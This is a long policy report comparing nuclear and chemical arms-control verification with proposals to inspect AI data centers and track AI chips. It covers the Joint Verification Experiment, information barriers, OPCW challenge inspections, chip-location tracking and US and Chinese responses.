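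When the project began, Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could record future Soviet nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). It later decided they could not. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test to shut down and seal the instruments. Restarting them was slow, and over the first weeks they were off about half the time. The Americans did get advance notice of tests that Moscow had previously kept secret.

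The United States was less welcoming. In July 1986 Cochran expected a Soviet team in Nevada by November, as NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported. The Reagan administration would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. Moscow refused to let them attend, so they could stay in the United States for only seven days and had to choose the sites from maps, slides and rock samples.

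The early results did not persuade the White House. In 1987 it rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while criticizing seismologists for lacking Soviet data. But in April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a longer program with the Soviet Academy, and Congress funded the American part. Four stations were operating by July 1990. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told the Senate that setting up the network and running it for a year cost a fraction of what one measurement by the administration's method would cost.

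The Soviet government had largely decided to allow monitoring before the Americans arrived. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban. Even Brezhnev's government had agreed to an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, although the United States withdrew its own proposal after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. The 1986 project shows that a private group can act quickly once a government is willing to allow monitoring, but it does not show that such a group can change a government's position.

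### A nuclear test at each other's site

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. For tests of about 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between the cable and the device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method requires the host to announce the test and let foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests.

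Soviet officials initially considered CORRTEX impractical for monitoring another country. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The White House hoped this would give Moscow the information it needed to accept CORRTEX, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

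Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140, the planned yield. These figures come from press reports, because the US government kept the official results secret even though Moscow was willing to release them. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated error of 30 percent, and Washington reasonably insisted that the test was legal. But it had accused Moscow of likely violations based on similarly uncertain readings. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test, calculated from seismic waves.

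Each government then accepted the method the other preferred. The verification rules they completed in 1990 gave CORRTEX and seismic measurements equal weight and designated three seismic stations in the Soviet Union for American use. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and ratification followed on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes this outcome to the experiment's success.

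That is only partly convincing, because Moscow had agreed to take part before there were any results. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Soviet testing policy had come to depend on not offending Washington while the two sides negotiated larger arms agreements. Still, the experiment let weapons scientists practice procedures that had existed only on paper. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

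Van Der Vink and Paine suspect that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a ban. But Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the method's limitations as virtues, because the more time governments spent on techniques irrelevant to a complete ban, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. An experiment that helps to verify one treaty can therefore also delay a stricter one.

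### How an information barrier works

CORRTEX measures the effects of an explosion on the surrounding rock. Measuring plutonium from a weapon is more sensitive, because its exact mass and composition can reveal how the weapon works. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor such material. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, who headed the agency's office for the project, reports that every method they considered could expose secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore designed an information barrier, which would examine a closed container as follows:

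1. Before any measurement, the parties agree on yes-or-no questions. The initiative chose three: does the container hold plutonium, is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and is the mass above an agreed minimum?
2. The host puts the container in an enclosure that lets no signals in or out, apart from the agreed answers.
3. A gamma-ray detector identifies the plutonium isotopes and their proportions. A neutron counter, combined with the gamma-ray data, gives the mass.
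4. A computer inside the enclosure compares the measurements with the agreed limits.
5. The inspectors see "pass" or "fail". If anyone opens the enclosure, a security system disables the equipment.

Suppose a container holds 4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and the agreed minimum is 2. The inspector learns from three passes that it holds at least 2 kilograms, but not that it holds 4. The minimum has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could reset it after each answer could halve the range of possible masses each time. Ten answers would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams.

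Both sides have to trust the same machine. The host worries that it could secretly store or transmit the measurements, while the inspector worries that hidden code could make it show a pass whatever is in the container. Separate machines would not help, because each side would still doubt the one the other had built.

Under the initiative's plan, the host country would manufacture the equipment and certify that it leaked nothing. The IAEA would then authenticate it, or satisfy itself that the answers were genuine. Shea called authentication the agency's "most challenging" task. The agency could test the equipment on reference samples, some of which should pass and some fail. But equipment that worked properly during the test might have a hidden switch for later use, and the agency could not check by looking at the secret measurements.

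### Why nobody used it

According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, Russia and the United States were close to accepting a model verification agreement by November 2001. They had also largely agreed on arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. But the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors, and a separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away from it. In 2002 the parties declared the initiative a success and ended it. Shea wrote in a later conference summary that the new administrations had chosen to "call it a success, and walk away".

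The working group concluded that there were no technical obstacles. This was probably too optimistic, since its members were judging their own work and had only recently struggled with authentication. Scientists did not demonstrate a prototype until 2009. The group had also avoided a harder problem by checking only for plutonium, not whether it came from a warhead. Even so, the two governments gave up before any technical problem forced them to. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still be the basis for new ones.

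### The Chinese exchanges

In the mid-1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts on test-ban verification and the protection of nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and tracking such material. The demonstration dealt with whether civilian material stayed where it should, a less sensitive question than the one the Trilateral Initiative had addressed.

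The exchanges ended amid allegations of Chinese espionage. In May 1999 a select committee of the US House of Representatives published the declassified Cox Report, which accused China of stealing design information on seven American warheads. China denied the accusation. Investigators thought the most serious loss, information about the W-88 warhead, occurred between 1984 and 1992, before the formal exchanges began. There is therefore no good public evidence that work on verification gave China the W-88 design, but the accusations made further cooperation between the laboratories very hard to defend in Washington.

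China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, while the laboratory exchanges were under way. Its bargaining over inspections and its wish for a peaceful environment explain that decision better than the small exchange program does. The exchanges produced no agreement to inspect either country's weapons sites.

### From plutonium to AI chips

An information barrier for AI might show whether a cluster of chips had exceeded an agreed amount of training, without revealing the model. The Trilateral Initiative makes this idea more plausible, but plutonium is easier to verify because the host cannot use software to change the ratio of two isotopes in a sealed container. Inspectors could test an AI device on a known training run, but the operator might run different code the next day. The parties would also have to revise their compute limit from time to time as algorithms improved, and each revision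 could give the inspectors a little more information.

The device would also be harder to trust. The Trilateral partners assumed that the host would build the equipment. If a Chinese data center used American-designed chips to produce the records, the host would have reason to distrust its own hardware. If it used Chinese chips, American inspectors would face the IAEA's authentication problem with far more complicated machines.

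Daley proposes joint tests of AI monitoring before governments harden their positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a model, though an imperfect one because its work took two decades. He wants short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially. The proposal is sensible, since the group's seismologists had a workable design ready when diplomats needed one.

The Soviet authorities probably found the stations near Semipalatinsk easier to accept because they could switch the equipment off during a weapons test. An AI trial could make a similar concession by using a commercial data center and a training run that both governments already knew about. A treaty could not let the host switch off the instruments whenever it liked, because the host could then hide a prohibited run.

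## How do AI data centers compare with nuclear and chemical weapons sites?

Most proposals for inspecting AI borrow from the regimes for missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons, so the value of these proposals depends partly on how closely a data center resembles the sites those regimes cover. A large data center is about as visible as a missile base, and inspectors could count its chips more exactly than they can measure plutonium. But it would be much harder for them to tell what the site was being used for, and its most valuable contents are easier to steal.

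### Four kinds of site

| Feature | Missile base | Enrichment plant | Chemical plant | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility from outside | High for silos, lower for mobile missiles | Mixed, since a state can hide a small plant | High for the plant, low for its product | High above about 10 megawatts, low for small sites |
| Distinguishability | High | Low for the machines, high for the material | Low | Low |
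| Integration with civilian work | Low | Limited to nuclear fuel | High | High |
| Number of sites | Dozens | Dozens at most | About 5,000 declared industrial sites | Hundreds to tens of thousands, depending on the size that counts |
| Usual owner | Armed forces | Governments and a few companies | Companies | Companies |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Years for the plant, less for the product | Months for the models, minutes for the workload |
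| What an inspector could take away | Locations, guard routines, warhead counts | Machine designs, plant capacity | Production methods | Model weights, code, training methods |

Satellites can photograph all four kinds of site, but analysts still have to recognize them. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the halls can look like other industrial buildings. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Small data centers are also hard to recognize because they use ordinary cooling equipment.

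Missile bases are the easiest to identify, because a missile in its silo leaves little doubt about its purpose. Enrichment plants are more ambiguous, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Most reactors use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 percent. Chemicals are less clear-cut. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the treaty defines a weapon largely by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and the type and quantity fit that use, so a laboratory that tests gas masks could not justify holding tonnes of nerve agent.

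Inspectors could try the same test at a data center by asking whether the declared business needs 100,000 chips. That might expose a company with few customers and a huge cluster. But a popular AI service can need as many chips as a prohibited training run, so quantity is a weaker clue at a data center than at a chemical site.

Missile bases do no civilian work. An enrichment plant may sell reactor fuel, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also classed chemical technology as weakly integrated, although an inspector at one plant may see several commercial processes. Cloud data centers mix different customers' work more thoroughly. Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, and Iran's state media said the one in Bahrain supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national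 security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). An inspector there might have come close to bank records, AI models and military data in one visit.

The number of data centers to inspect depends on the size threshold an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate includes data centers that do no AI work, but it probably misses many Chinese sites, and companies have built more since. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspecting the data centers above 10 megawatts might be a job of similar size, while covering all those above 0.1 megawatts would be a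 bigger job than the OPCW's. The American Chemical Society reports that the OPCW had visited just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by June 2014.

Ownership affects inspectors' access because a company may challenge an inspection in court, whereas a government can order its own soldiers to open the gate. It also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent computing capacity in another country to avoid checks based on where the hardware is. A state could then sponsor a prohibited training run with no suspicious buildings on its territory.

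Missiles stay in service for decades. A plant that switches from making reactor fuel to making bomb material has to process uranium further, which takes time and leaves material that inspectors can measure. A data center, by contrast, can switch from serving customers to training a model by loading different software.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards start with a declaration of how much nuclear material a state has and where. Inspectors then check the books of each facility, much as an auditor would:

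missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

A plant that begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should hold 110. If inspectors measure 104, the operator has to account for the 6-kilogram difference.

Measurement is never exact, and the errors matter at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so accounting records alone could not rule out a serious theft.

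Cameras and seals help fill this gap. An inspector measures a container, closes it with a numbered seal and leaves a camera running in the storage hall. Neither device can stop anyone from taking the material. But if the seal is intact on the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds and the inspector need not repeat it.

This system works for material that a state declares. After inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear program, governments strengthened the search for secret sites, as Baker describes. Inspectors now follow up on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own analysis. They can investigate suspicious places much more easily in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol.

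Accounting would work well for chips, in one respect better than for plutonium, because chips can be counted individually, whereas some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. Seals would work less well. Plutonium cannot be made into a bomb while it stays in a sealed container, but chips can train a prohibited model inside a sealed rack. A seal on the rack would show that the chips were still there, but inspectors would also have to seal the power supply to show that the chips were idle.

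### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

This kind of accounting works poorly for the chemical industry because it handles so many substances in so many places. Trapp describes the OPCW's approach to most of the industry as closer to risk assessment and spot checks. Challenge inspections are meant to cover what those checks might miss.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires the requesting member to explain its suspicion and provide appropriate supporting information. The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council at the same time. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive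 or clearly outside the convention.

Stopping the inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Members who abstain therefore help the inspection go ahead. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection instead needs 30 of 51 members to vote for it.

The director-general chooses the inspectors, who cannot be nationals of the accusing or accused country. The convention's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable for inspecting an undeclared site.

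| Hours after the team reaches the country | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| By hour 108 | The host gives the team access inside |

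An uncooperative host can delay entry until five days after notification, and up to 24 hours can pass before anyone has to record traffic leaving the site. While the two sides negotiate, inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles under agreed limits, and sample air, soil and waste water from a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the boundary. They cannot search people or personal cars leaving the site.

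Once inside, the team has at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. Under managed access, which applies throughout, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present. It may also let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. The Executive Council reviews the final report and decides whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

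These rules would work well for finding hardware at a data center, because an operator could not remove 100,000 chips in five days without heavy traffic, most of it on record. But the operator could stop a training run and delete the logs in minutes, and an employee could leave with the model on a pocket-sized drive. Chemicals, by contrast, tend to leave residues that inspectors can sample later. Managed access would also need rewriting, because logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects incidental secrets, while at a data center it would hide what the inspectors had come to check.

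### Why has nobody requested one?

No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of an expert workshop, cites politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request as reasons. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

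An inconclusive visit could also embarrass the accuser. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find chemical munitions and might at best uncover a pattern of anomalies. Practical problems could add to the risk. In the workshop's fictional case, a 700-acre industrial complex required 30 inspectors, airlines could carry only ten per flight, and the OPCW had to cut routine visits to pay for the trip.

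Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer another explanation, that governments hold back from requesting an inspection when the suspected violator has a great power behind it. That power would have difficulty stopping an inspection, since it would need to find 31 votes on the Executive Council within 12 hours. It could more easily block a finding afterwards. The Council needs two-thirds of its members, or 28, to decide that there was a violation, so 14 could prevent this by withholding their votes. Accusers may therefore expect to get an inspection but not a decision that there was a violation.

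Syria had such a patron in Russia. A US-led coalition carried out airstrikes against Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma on April 7, 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. An inspection would have been slower and less dramatic, but it might have produced evidence about that target which other governments found harder to dismiss.

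Governments also have other options. The OPCW has usually preferred informal clarification and technical help, according to Trapp, and has used special missions to investigate chemical attacks. In November 2026 Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Searching a suspected factory may not settle a dispute about who used a chemical.

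The right to demand an inspection may still have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many. Several countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, have held practice inspections at their own sites. A British official concluded from such trials that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." This is encouraging, but the British government was testing its own buildings, with no hostile power seeking access.

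### Who inspects whom in 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew their proposals from a wider review of past treaties. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students to work with its data for two days. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They recorded whether the parties inspected each other, the treaty created a new inspectorate, or an existing organization did the work.

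The parties carried out the inspections themselves in 95 percent of bilateral treaty cases. Institutions supplied the inspectors in 4.9 percent of bilateral cases and 47.4 percent of multilateral ones. These percentages would fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so the underlying counts are probably small. Institutional inspectors were eight to nine times as likely as the parties' own inspectors to use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras. All ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means and all seven prohibiting concealment were in bilateral treaties.

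Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, modeled partly on the OPCW. Continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services would come first, and inspections would follow up anything suspicious. An unusual reading could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

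The figures show what negotiators chose but don't measure how well it worked. Institutions may use more remote monitoring because they tend to deal with fixed nuclear plants and seismic signals, which suit instruments. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms used no institutional inspectors. An agreement between only the United States and China would be bilateral, and the precedent for bilateral agreements is that each side sends its own inspectors, as both superpowers did at Votkinsk and Magna. The automatic trigger is a good answer to the reluctance to accuse, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as unusual, and the host would still have to let inspectors in.

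Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three places where the analogy with arms control fails, one of which is dual use. They note that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. This overstates the contrast, because the OPCW's industrial inspections mostly concern chemicals with ordinary commercial uses. Still, laboratory tests can identify a chemical more reliably than any test can identify a dangerous model.

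Pay could also make it hard to recruit inspectors for AI data centers. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. A shortage of experts would matter most for examining workloads, since checking serial numbers against an inventory requires careful technicians, not leading AI researchers.

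The remaining difference is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months and inspection rules would have to keep up, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution, because its definition of a weapon covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, while its routine inspections follow a list of known chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a shorter list of things to inspect, although the list would need revising far more often.

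### Counting a warhead, understanding a model

New START inspectors could count covered warheads without learning their design, and a limit on the number of AI chips could be verified in the same way. Counting chips would not be enough to verify a limit on training, because a person or a trusted machine would have to examine what the chips were computing to tell a prohibited training run from a permitted translation service.

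Inspecting AI data centers is risky because models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the theft, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a shortage in the books and the thief has to carry a heavy, radioactive metal past detectors. An expert may not even need a drive to take training methods, because they could remember the main idea and write it down after the visit.

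Nuclear and chemical sites also hold knowledge worth stealing, and in 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal it. But a rival that steals a centrifuge design still needs a factory, materials and years of work to use it, whereas a rival with enough chips could start using stolen model weights almost at once.

Copying also makes it harder to undo a violation. American and Soviet officers could watch the last SS-20 being destroyed and sign a report that it was gone. If a state trained a prohibited model and later agreed to delete it, inspectors could watch the deletion but never be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

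### Data centers as targets

A data center is also a more attractive target than a missile silo, which is designed to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The drone strikes of March 1, 2026, damaged the structure of Amazon's facilities, interrupted their power and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. An attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

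Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Much of this equipment is already visible in satellite images. Inspectors would learn more about the backup systems, and could tell from usage records which of several similar buildings was training the most important model. The usage records are probably the more dangerous information, since an attacker with a few drones needs to know where to send them.

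The risk of nuclear war protected American and Soviet missile bases even after each country had told the other where its bases were. But Iran has shown that a state may be willing to attack a data center during a conventional conflict.

### Countable, scarce and power-hungry

Several features of AI chips nevertheless make monitoring easier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board stresses that computing power is measurable and that states can restrict access to it. Chipmaking is also concentrated at TSMC, so inspectors at a handful of factories could record almost every new advanced AI chip before it reached a customer. By contrast, thousands of plants handle chemicals relevant to weapons.

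Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because the machinery is too large and complex. If they are right, inspectors would mainly have to worry about chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million of these would still have no known owner after closer tracing. In one place, these chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts and be very hard to hide. Spread over a thousand sites, they would draw only one megawatt at each, but training a single model across them would be much harder. Smuggling would also remain possible, because standalone chips such as the H100 are small enough to carry.

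In 2023, Baker was fairly optimistic about the comparison with nuclear weapons. He found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is reassuring but can't rule out violations that nobody noticed. Baker argued that the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips without exposing what is on them. In 2025, he and his colleagues still doubted that the chips' security features were strong enough.

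His other condition is easier to meet. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI and expanding it when governments want more. Counting chips would be a sensible start because it requires no access to models. It would also give inspectors and hosts some practice working together, though not in the harder task of checking software.

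## How have the three governments responded to proposals to observe AI compute?

The United States may soon begin counting and locating AI chips, but only in other countries. China has objected to American control over the chips its companies use, and Russia has said very little. None of the three has publicly offered a rival access to its data centers.

### Tracking exported chips

American export rules ban exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded them. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links the bill to a congressional report that concluded DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used restricted Nvidia chips. Also in March 2026, the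 Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported chips are. The main options are facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department would choose the method, and one would be enough.

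The inspections would resemble the counting visits in arms control proposals. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), describes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" where the buyer is permitted to use the chips. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. INF inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after landing, which made it harder to move missiles before an inspection. But the word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them.

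Pings would instead locate a chip by timing its reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip that belongs in Singapore but is in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and installs it in another machine in Singapore.

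In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

His account became more believable at the end of November, when Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can locate chips for US government audits, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. But the announcement does not show that Nvidia can track a smuggler's chips, which is harder than tracking those of a cooperative customer.

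By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement.

### Who is renting the chips?

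A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that never leave their approved building, so even perfect location tracking would find nothing wrong.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on such rentals. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small amount of compute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers companies with Chinese parents, as well as intermediaries that knowingly serve them. Existing data center operators have 90 days to get licenses.

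The threshold is low compared with the limits in draft AI agreements. At 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days and 10²⁵ in a little over a year. They would draw less than one megawatt, too little for analysts to find them reliably from outside. Enforcement therefore depends on what operators disclose about their customers. The rule treats any data center that does not disclose this information as a possible violator. The US government could learn a good deal about foreign data centers without sending anyone inside.

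It can also be hard to tell who uses a large site. ChinaTalk found that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor held about 94 percent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. It used financial information to identify the likely main tenant of two of them. The operator of those two, DayOne, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a global company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

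This kind of customer may qualify for the rule's hardest exemption to verify. Operators need no license for compute that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses the next video. The companies can use it to rank or suggest content but not to generate it. The same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a model at night, so officials would need usage records or some way to examine the workloads. ChinaTalk notes that the bureau alone will decide how to interpret and verify the exemption. The United States has yet to show how it will distinguish permitted workloads from prohibited ones, which is the hardest problem in compute monitoring.

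ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The estimates are uncertain, and in April the newsletter put the overall share at more than a third. It also warns that the rule will achieve little unless the Commerce Department enforces it. The bureau will decide on licenses case by case without published criteria, and the rule does not currently cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

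President Trump went further at a press conference on November 20, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Trump said that his government would stop data centers from moving abroad, where he thought China would end up with them, and would heavily penalize companies that tried to move them. Bessent said that Trump meant data centers built by American companies, though Bessent had not yet discussed the policy with him. If the government carried out the policy, more of the world's advanced chips would stay in the United States, where foreign inspectors would need the government's permission to see them.

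### International rules and American auditors

These measures let the United States watch others, but it has been much less willing to discuss international oversight of its own AI industry. On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

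A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was striking because the United States had rejected the convention's verification protocol in 2001. Trump proposed using AI to check for biological weapons, but said nothing about letting anyone check American AI.

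Trump's position had changed little by the time he went to Shenzhen in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his argument that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump and Kratsios objected to global rules and institutions, but neither specifically ruled out an agreement with China alone in which each country would monitor the other.

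At home, the administration prefers voluntary oversight. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported pacing the development of the most advanced AI, which put pressure on governments to act. On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. It has no legal force. The audits may get companies used to outside scrutiny, which would be useful if the United States ever agreed to inspections. But the accord does not commit companies to admitting Chinese officials, which would carry very different security risks.

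### The H20 dispute

China's best-known objection to chip tracking concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made weak enough to sell in China under American export rules. The US government blocked sales in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that give an outsider access or control.

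The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited American experts who claimed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence that the H20 had one.

Beijing's broader suspicion was reasonable. Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act, and 16 months later Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to use software that could locate their chips for American audits. Location tracking doesn't disable a chip, but the act would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse and theft, so Beijing has no assurance that the requirements will be limited to location tracking.

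Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In the autumn of 2025, press reports described instructions to stop buying another Nvidia chip and to use only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centers. These steps also helped Chinese chipmakers, so fear of American surveillance was probably not the only motive.

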